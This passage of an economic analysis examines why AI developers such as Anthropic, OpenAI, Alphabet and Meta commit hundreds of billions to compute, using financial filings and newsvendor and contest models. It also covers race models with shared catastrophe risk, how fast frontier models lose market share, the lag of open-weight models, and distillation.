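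The net loss is much larger and has little to do with running the business. Anthropic raised part of its money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the shares it would owe became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays nothing. In the first half of 2026, this revaluation of notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion net loss. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to fair-value accounting on agreements to sell notes, which brings the total to slightly more than the entire loss. Over the same period, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. The pattern was similar in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). These losses don't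 show that Anthropic is indifferent to profit, since they are large mainly because the company's value went up.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to explain by expected sales than its current costs are. Published totals for these commitments range from $517 billion to about $901 billion, depending on what they include and when they were calculated.

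The estimates of Anthropic's compute spending that fall in the low and middle $500 billions seem to leave out most of its chip leases. Parekh gave a total of $517 billion in September. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the October 26 prospectus to estimate $542 billion to $567 billion, with $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. From the same prospectus, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion after adding chip leases. Parekh's later total of about $800 billion also includes chip leases, with about $161 billion for five-year leases on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom.

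Anthropic's November 2 filing put its purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, including some agreed after September 30. The November 10 amendment put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

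Because the $900 billion is spread over those years, it is a more ordinary business risk than it first appears, though still a very large one. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments. The commitments average about $106 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic kept spending 48 to 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need average revenue of roughly $180 billion to $220 billion a year, about three times the present rate. Revenue would triple in less than a year if it kept growing 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter. At 25 percent a year, tripling would take about five years, and the contracts would become very hard to pay for. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about two years of payments at the initial rate.

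Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than the company itself has. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which is consistent with trying to match its income to its bills.

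Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could meet its obligations even if demand was weak. A company that mainly wanted the largest possible lead would accept a greater risk of ruin. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed many of these contracts, and only Anthropic knows what its 10th-percentile scenario is now.

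### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's spending is much harder to explain by current sales. Its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The article also reports that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

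OpenAI, with about $750 billion of compute commitments by Parekh's count, is in a weaker position than Anthropic was two quarters earlier. This could mean that OpenAI cares less about profit, but it could equally mean that it made the same kind of bet and had worse luck, since Anthropic sold early to businesses while OpenAI relied longer on consumers, many of whom pay nothing. OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that it does want the revenue. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a last resort, and it now earns most of its revenue from businesses.

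SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced its first profit as a public company in October 2026, and Parekh credits its AI business. That business includes renting out chips. Between May and October, SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, using Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. A company that wanted chips mainly in order to lead would use them to train its own models rather than rent them to one of the strongest developers in the field. SpaceX therefore appears to have put revenue ahead of its own AI capability. But it may have had more chips than xAI could use. Musk, who controls SpaceX, also has a long quarrel with OpenAI, so he may not mind helping OpenAI's main competitor.

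### Compute for research and compute for customers

A developer can use its compute to answer customers' requests, which is plainly commercial, or to develop new models, which could be meant to prepare next year's products, extend a lead, or both.

The published figures for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 are not quite consistent. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as pay. If the $2.4 billion is right and covers all the compute that paying customers used, those customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the $8.945 billion. Most of the rest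 would have gone to research, and some to serving free users.

By that estimate, Anthropic could have made a very large operating profit in early 2026 if it had stopped developing new models. The profit would not have lasted long, because customers can leave at short notice and rivals release better models every few months. A purely commercial company in this market would therefore spend heavily on research too. The high research share is better evidence of investment for future years than of a desire for control over rivals.

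Research compute may also grow for a reason that has little to do with current customers. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument starts from a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI assistants double a company's effective research labour, progress rises by only about 46 percent, because the researchers have more ideas but no more chips to test them on. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Tadepalli concludes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy compute in proportion. On this account, spending is growing partly because AI is useful in its own development.

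Anthropic has told investors that it intends to rely on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting this as the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, even the commercial plan Anthropic has put to shareholders depends on staying near the front in capability. Someone investing for sales and someone investing for the lead in capability would then agree on the research budget and disagree only over what to do with the results.

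### What investors' reactions add

If a company's share price falls after it announces more spending, that suggests investors think the extra spending will earn less than it costs. The managers may still be seeking profit rather than power over rivals, because they may know more about demand than investors do or be more optimistic.

The share price falls of October 2026 are weak evidence even of investors' doubts about AI. Alphabet's shares dropped by almost 13 percent after its results, which took about $500 billion off its market value, and Amazon's dropped by roughly 7 percent. Neither company had changed its spending plans for 2026, but both had reported lower revenue and earnings than analysts expected. Growth at Google's search business had slowed to 12 percent when analysts expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was taking its users. Microsoft's revenue and earnings beat expectations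 and its shares rose by about 4 percent, although it too was spending at close to record levels. Alphabet and Amazon also told investors to expect much more spending in 2027, which may have contributed to the falls, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the disappointing results.

Investors could read about Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments before deciding whether to buy its shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offer price, in a week when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Many investors evidently believe that the commitments can pay off. But this does little to show whether they expect ordinary profits or a prize for winning a contest, since shareholders would hope to gain from either.

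### How much is left of the older objection

Critics used to argue that no plausible amount of sales could justify developers' spending, so something else must be driving it. In early 2025, the accounts supported the first claim. Anthropic was spending $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and a company spending at that rate is either very optimistic about future sales or pursuing another goal.

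Revenue growth since then has greatly weakened the objection. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. At the start of 2026, that run rate was less than 5 percent of the four large companies' planned capital expenditure for the year. By August it was about 14 percent, even though the companies had raised their plans. The boldest forecasts of 2024 were more accurate than the sceptics' calculations, so a profit-seeking company could have made them in good faith.

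The gap is still wide, and run rates can be misleading. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Landymore notes that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Anthropic expects its own growth to slow. If the two companies' combined revenue only doubled each year from August 2026, it would take about two years to reach the $438 billion of sales in the break-even example. By then, servers with a five-year life would be about halfway through it.

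Sales explain less of Meta's spending than of any other large spender's. Meta has told investors that its Muse models take a lot of compute to run, that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that they will be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Most of those revenue lines are still to come, but Meta is spending at least $135 billion in 2026. Better advertising pays for some of this, and the rest may reflect the wish for "relevance" that MBI Deep Dives attributes to founders such as Zuckerberg.

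## How does rivalry raise the amount developers invest?

Rivalry can raise a developer's spending even if nobody wants power over anybody else. A company that runs short of compute may lose customers to competitors that have some to spare, so it builds extra capacity as a precaution, though it would build some even without rivals. Rivals can also compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each then spends to improve its odds, and the prize is worth more to those who hope to control the technology.

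### Building before demand is known

A company has to choose the size of a data centre long before it knows how many customers will want to use it. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the morning's papers before knowing how many people will buy one.

Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short, mainly the profit on a sale that the company could not make. Let Co be the cost of having one unit spare. Suppose the company already plans a certain capacity, and F is the probability that demand will not exceed it. One more unit saves Cu with probability 1 − F and wastes Co with probability F. Adding units is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens where

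F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If each unit of unmet demand costs a company 3 and each unit of spare capacity costs 1, the company should build to the 75th percentile of the demand it thinks possible. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The company should then build 75 units, although average demand is 50. It will have spare capacity three times out of four, but its expected cost will be 37.5, compared with 50 if it builds for average demand.

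Uncertainty itself raises the amount the company needs to invest. If demand were sure to fall between 25 and 75 units, the average would still be 50, but the company would need to build only 62.5.

A company can expect to have too much capacity and still be investing only for profit. The finance blogger Dubach writes in *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in September 2025 that an AI bubble was possible, and that Meta spent $72 billion anyway. Zuckerberg could have believed that overbuilding was likely and still have thought it would cost less than having too little capacity.

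### What Alphabet's executives have said

The best-known statement of this reasoning dates from July 2024, when a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet whether the cloud companies might be overbuilt by the following year. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said surplus infrastructure would last a long time and Alphabet could use it in its other products, which implies that Co was low. He also said that failing to invest "to be at the front" had much more significant downsides, which implies that Cu was high.

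Pichai's point about surplus infrastructure is the capacity rule in plain words. His point about being at the front is more ambiguous, because that is a position relative to rivals. He may have been thinking of a prize for the leader, or equally of the commercial motive of protecting Google's already lucrative search business, which a rival's AI might damage.

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $13 billion in the quarter Pichai was discussing. By the third quarter of 2026, it was nearly four times as much and equal to 121 percent of Alphabet's cash from operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter. Pichai's argument about reusing surplus capacity is weaker at this scale because search and YouTube can use only a limited number of idle chips.

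In 2026 Alphabet's executives talked more about existing customers. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* (2026) ties the original spending plan for the year to customer demand and growing opportunities. In March its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, explained that her staff first add up demand from inside the company and from cloud customers, according to the transcript published by Alphabet (2026). They then work out how much compute this requires and what it costs, and estimate the return on each use. Alphabet expected to spend about $75 billion in 2025 but spent $91 billion. Ashkenazi said that spending can exceed the plan when construction goes faster than expected, and that demand had also been greater than Alphabet anticipated. She valued being able to move capacity between uses, which keeps Co low.

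The procedure Ashkenazi described does not depend on what rivals spend. She was speaking to investors, who like to hear that spending follows demand, but Alphabet's repeated shortages of cloud capacity make her account believable.

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, similarly said in October that the company was still "capacity constrained". Lake (2026) quotes her in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* on why it could not wait: "By the time you need it, it's too late." This is the newsvendor's problem of having to commit to supply before knowing demand, and it would arise even without a race.

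Porat was also answering a warning from Chris Wood, head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. Wood expects the American AI boom to end in massive destruction of capital, because cheap Chinese open-weight models will turn language models into a commodity. Porat replied that it was illogical to think a company with more demand than it could serve would fail to earn a return. This only partly answers Wood, because the shortage exists at today's prices and his forecast is about future ones. If prices fall sharply, a company loses less money by building too little and more by building too much, so it should build less. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, suggests that not investing is arguably the bigger risk for Alphabet, while companies with less capital are more exposed.

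### Why the same rule makes a smaller company cautious

For an independent laboratory, Co, the cost of a spare unit of compute, can include bankruptcy. Dubach quotes a February 2026 interview in which Dario Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it. If Anthropic's 10th-percentile planning scenario were a capacity target, it would imply that a spare unit cost the company nine times as much as a missing one. This inference is rough, because Amodei used the scenario to judge whether Anthropic could pay its bills in a bad year.

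The rule may also help explain why Anthropic paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. A company that commits to little compute in advance can rent more if demand turns out to be strong, so it loses only the premium and keeps the sale. But Anthropic's long-term commitments are now too large for this to be its whole approach.

Competitors affect the calculation mainly through Cu. If customers had nowhere else to go, many would wait, and a shortage would only delay the revenue. When there are competitors, customers may leave for good. If that raised Cu from 3 to 9 in the earlier example, the company would build 90 units instead of 75. It would build the extra 15 to keep its customers, and would gain nothing from a competitor's weakness in itself.

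When several companies do this at once for the same customers, they can together build far more capacity than those customers want to rent. This happened to the American companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Dubach writes that they relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2001 only 5 percent of the installed capacity was in use. Bad forecasts and fear of missing out are enough to explain such overbuilding.

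### Spending to win a prize

A contest adds a reason to spend that has nothing to do with serving customers. In the simplest model of one, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the contestants spend. Suppose the prize is worth V, one firm spends x, and its rivals together spend R. The firm's expected gain is

V × x / (x + R) − x

An extra dollar of spending raises the expected prize by V × R / (x + R)². The firm keeps spending until that increase is worth exactly one dollar. If there are n equal firms, they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

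V × (n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, and therefore x = V(n − 1) / n²

With three firms and a prize of $900 billion, each spends $900 billion × 2/9, or $200 billion. Each firm's one-in-three chance of winning is worth $300 billion on average, so its expected profit is $100 billion. If all three cut their spending to $20 billion, their odds would be the same and each would be $180 billion better off. But any one of them could then improve its odds cheaply by spending more, so the lower spending would not last without an agreement.

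The $900 billion could be entirely commercial, such as the additional profit that goes to whichever developer most customers settle on. Suppose that control of the leading AI is worth a further $450 billion to each firm, apart from anything it sells. The prize becomes $1,350 billion and each firm spends $300 billion. Wanting control therefore raises investment by half, with no change in expected sales.

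An outsider could not tell from the $300 billion why the firms were spending it, because they would spend the same amount if control were worth nothing to them and the commercial prize were $1,350 billion. To detect the strategic motive from spending, the outsider would need an independent estimate of the commercial prize, and developers' own forecasts of it have changed enormously from year to year.

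Developers may also have different motives. If only one of the three firms values control, then by the same method it spends $337.5 billion and wins half the time, while the others spend about $169 billion each. Total spending rises from $600 billion to $675 billion, much less than the $900 billion if all three valued control, because the other two cut their spending. A single developer with strategic aims could therefore affect who leads the field more than how much the field spends.

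The number of firms matters too. For a prize of $900 billion:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 billion | $450 billion | $225 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| 4 | $169 billion | $675 billion | $56 billion |
| 5 | $144 billion | $720 billion | $36 billion |
| 10 | $81 billion | $810 billion | $9 billion |

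Each newcomer makes the others spend less, but the total rises and competition uses up more of the prize.

In the simple contest, a firm's best response to higher spending by its rivals is sometimes to spend less. Its best choice is √(V × R) − R, where V is the value of the prize and R is its rivals' combined spending. If its two rivals together raise their spending from $400 billion to $500 billion, it should cut its own from $200 billion to about $171 billion, because each dollar now adds less to its chance of winning. It should respond to an increase by spending more only while its rivals' combined spending is below a quarter of the prize. Commentators nonetheless often describe AI spending as an arms race in which each increase provokes another, and Dubach argues that a company that slows down is betting that the shift to AI is smaller than its competitors believe. When real companies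 match each other's increases, they may be treating a rival's budget as evidence of how large the market or the prize will be. Evidence that either will be larger is also a good reason to build more under the capacity rule.

### What the simple contest leaves out

The model leaves out customers, so its firms get only a chance of winning for their money, whereas a real developer that comes second still owns data centres and can sell what they produce. The model also assumes that every firm can find $200 billion, which few can do, and that firms choose their spending once, when real developers revise their plans every few months. The result depends heavily on how much spending improves a firm's chance of winning. If the odds depended on the square root of spending, each of the three firms would spend only $100 billion.

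There may also be no single prize. Critics writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argue that competition in AI has no finish line. Rivals copy, distil and reverse-engineer what the leader does, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. The critics also see few network effects in AI products, meaning a product does not become much more useful to each customer as others join, so being first gives a company little hold on the market. If they are right, V is small, and its size depends largely on how long a lead lasts. But company leaders set budgets by how large they believe the prize is, and they could be wrong for years.

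The simple contest also assumes that firms start level, whereas real developers can see who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could choose faster but unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Being behind made participants take more risk, though it could have made them give up. The game was stylised, and they had nothing like a developer's capital or customers to lose, so the result only suggests how executives might behave.

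### Gan's race between three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a much fuller model, in which laboratories compete to arrive first but share the danger of a catastrophe. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

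Each laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, a laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute to research on stronger models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It can change the research share, but the safety share is fixed and customers get the rest. Halving the research share to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months, from 18 months to 22, because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress and a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

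The danger rises as models become more capable, and rises further when they improve quickly. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces it. A laboratory that goes slowly therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, although it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain. Each laboratory tries to maximise

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value without the prize)

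A laboratory's chance of winning depends on when it and its rivals arrive. In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

A laboratory in this position has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. The benefit is a reduction in the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger added up over the whole period. Gan derives the smallest reduction that would persuade a laboratory to wait:

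Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. The discounting term is Nr rather than r because each laboratory bears only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the discounting term is 0.75 percent a month and the contest term is 7.5 percent. Racing laboratories therefore wait a month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, they accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

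| Case | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

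The difference between 18 and 69 months depends on a racing speed that Gan put into the model at the start. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would devote half their compute to research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Discounting and the shared hazard could account for only 0.75 of the required 8.3 points, so the contest had to account for the rest.

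Any other reason a real laboratory has for doing so much research would therefore count as part of the contest. The most obvious reason is customers, since a real laboratory such as Anthropic needs research just to keep them. Gan leaves customer services out of the payoff, so laboratories in the model earn nothing from having a better product during the takeoff period. Even the prize in the model is commercial leadership. Gan's paper thus shows how a contest of a given strength would affect developers' choices, but not how strong the real contest is or whether anyone in it wants control.

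The importance of the contest also depends on how dangerous AI is. Ending the contest while leaving the shared hazard in place closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule at a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 percent of the gap at a 25 percent chance. Ending the contest after dealing with the shared hazard closes only 39 and 20 percent, respectively. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make laboratories put more than half their compute into research, even without a contest.

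Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although the chance in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. In this model, executives who put the full-speed chance at 10 percent would race even if there were no prize for winning. An observer could infer from their speed that they thought AI fairly safe, but not whether they wanted power.

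Gan also considers a world in which every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capability. No laboratory can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep much of their research private, so their releases would slow development less.

In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do, so the model does not explain how much they invest in total. Rivalry only shifts compute from serving customers to research. Under the common rule, almost 95 percent of compute would serve customers, so a slower race would not have to mean fewer data centres.

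A real decision about scarce chips is better evidence of priorities than a fitted number. In July 2026 Alphabet's managers told investors that its own chips went first to developing frontier AGI, then to Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the call. Alphabet was also renting outside capacity, at a high short-term cost, to satisfy large customers. It was still turning away cloud business, so putting model development first meant giving up some sales. But model development did not necessarily get the largest share of computing capacity. Ashkenazi had said in March that just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud that year, and that its frontier models supported the entire company. A company that wanted only future sales could have the same priorities.

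### When there are more competitors

In Gan's model, every new laboratory brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed amount of resources divided among more firms. Each firm can spend its share on speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, or on safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Rivalry can therefore make the industry as a whole move faster and more dangerously by shifting investment from safety to speed, without changing the total amount invested.

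They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

As a simplified example, suppose two firms are trying to build AGI. There is a 50 percent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe costing each firm $50 billion, whichever of them built it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains $30 billion. With equal chances of winning, each firm expects to lose $17.5 billion. A firm that drops out while the other continues expects to lose $25 billion, assuming that its departure does not make a catastrophe less likely. Neither firm therefore gains by stopping alone, even though both would be better off if AGI were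 not built.

A company may therefore keep investing while warning of disaster because it expects others to go ahead, even if it believes its own warnings and isn't confident that the prize is worth the danger. Bueno de Mesquita thinks a company may also support regulation out of self-interest rather than public-minded restraint, since common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

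In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, extra money can make the race safer because firms can spend on safety as well as speed. When the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, extra money makes the race more dangerous.

Rivalry can also give a company a reason to delay deploying AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI. If the first to deploy gains a lasting advantage, firms deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But a firm may instead wait and learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. The less it costs to learn from the leader and catch up later, the less reason a firm has to invest in being first.

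## Can a lead in capability be kept, and do developers try to keep it?

How much a developer should pay to be first depends on how long it can stay first. Leads among released models have so far been short. Rivals' newer models take most of a leading model's market within half a year, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Some developers expect leads to grow once AI carries out most AI research. In the meantime, they restrict who can use their best models and who can read their research, though sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to keeping a lead.

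### How fast a model loses value

A trained model loses value because better ones arrive, not because it wears out. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly this happens. Their sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from almost every developer and can switch by changing one line of text. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, using old copies of OpenRouter's web pages. They added prices and test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

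Zhang and colleagues tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue, starting four weeks after it appeared to exclude the launch period. They classed a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. The median frontier version lost half its share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share.

They explain this with a model of demand in which buyers compare the capability and price of everything on sale that week. If prices stay the same, the logarithm of a version's share falls each year by about

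θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is how fast the competing models improve. For programming, θ is about 3, g is about 1 and s is small, so the formula gives a loss of about 6 percent a week. The actual loss was about 8 percent. Over twelve kinds of use the formula was right on average, but it failed for translation, where frontier versions did not lose share. Versions used for programming lost half their share in nine weeks, while those used for role-play took 29. Because programmers care a great deal about capability, the best programming model wins a large market and also loses it quickly.

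Rivals' newer versions took about 84 percent of the lost share on average, and the developer's own newer versions took 14 percent. The developer's portion rises to about a third if buyers treat its models as close substitutes for one another. Only 28 frontier versions stayed on sale long enough for this calculation, but even at the low end of the margin of error, rivals took 63 percent.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly. A version's income can also hold steady while its share falls, if the market is growing. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers'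 revenue, that version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

A single model is thus a poor strategic asset, because what it offers is scarce for only a few months. The ability to make the next model lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single version loses 96 percent of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries forward into later versions loses 39 to 50 percent. A company that wants a lasting advantage should therefore protect its methods, data and staff more carefully than any one product.

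Such fast depreciation also explains some of the spending without assuming that developers seek power. About $75 to $86 of every $100 they invest in model versions only replaces value that existing versions have lost. A company that only wanted to keep its current customers would still have to spend most of that money.

### Whether the race wastes money

One might expect such a race to be wasteful, but Zhang and colleagues find that developers invest too little if rivals do not change their strategies in response. A developer that improves its model takes profit from its rivals, which benefits the company without benefiting society. It also gives customers more value than they pay for, which benefits society without benefiting the company. It invests too much if the profit it takes is larger than the value it gives away, and too little if it is smaller. In their model the ratio of the two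 is

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is the developer's share and s₀ is the share of open-weight alternatives that sell at cost, from which there is no profit to take. If both shares are 20 percent, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or three quarters, which is also their estimate for the marketplace.

This result depends on an assumption about how companies set prices, and Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of customers' sensitivity to price is too low to fit that assumption. If developers charge more than the model assumes, they could be investing too much after all. The calculation also leaves out the danger of a catastrophe, which makes racing so harmful in Gan's model. Still, the result suggests that large budgets are not in themselves a sign of excess. If the market rewards improvement too little, a developer that also wanted control might spend closer to the amount that is best for customers.

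### Open-weight models, falling prices and distillation

Open-weight models limit how long a lead is worth paying for, because developers can't charge much for capability that anyone can run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measured capability with an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

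Newer estimates for particular skills put the lag somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, as of September 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity, as of October. The British government's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

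Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. All these comparisons also use closed models that are already on sale. If the leading developers have stronger models in-house, open-weight models are further behind than the comparisons show.

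A model can be months out of date and still be good enough for a customer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. This lowers prices sharply. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year, or by a third in four months and half in seven. The fall comes from new models that offer more for the money, as developers seldom cut the prices of models already on sale.

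Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers keep up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 describes training a much smaller open model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The small model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. It solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) instead, which was also more expensive. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so distillation is more useful for catching up with the leaders than for overtaking them.

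In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to tell how many months this saved them, since they have capable researchers of their own, and Anthropic has an interest in attributing their progress to copying.

### When a lead could grow

Recursive self-improvement might reverse this pattern. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" in its prospectus and warns that the company could lose to rivals without it. The warning may overstate what managers believe, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong. A business whose products lose half their market share in twelve weeks would also want faster research for purely commercial reasons.

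Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are already automating more of the work of building their successors. The best outside evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and it tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

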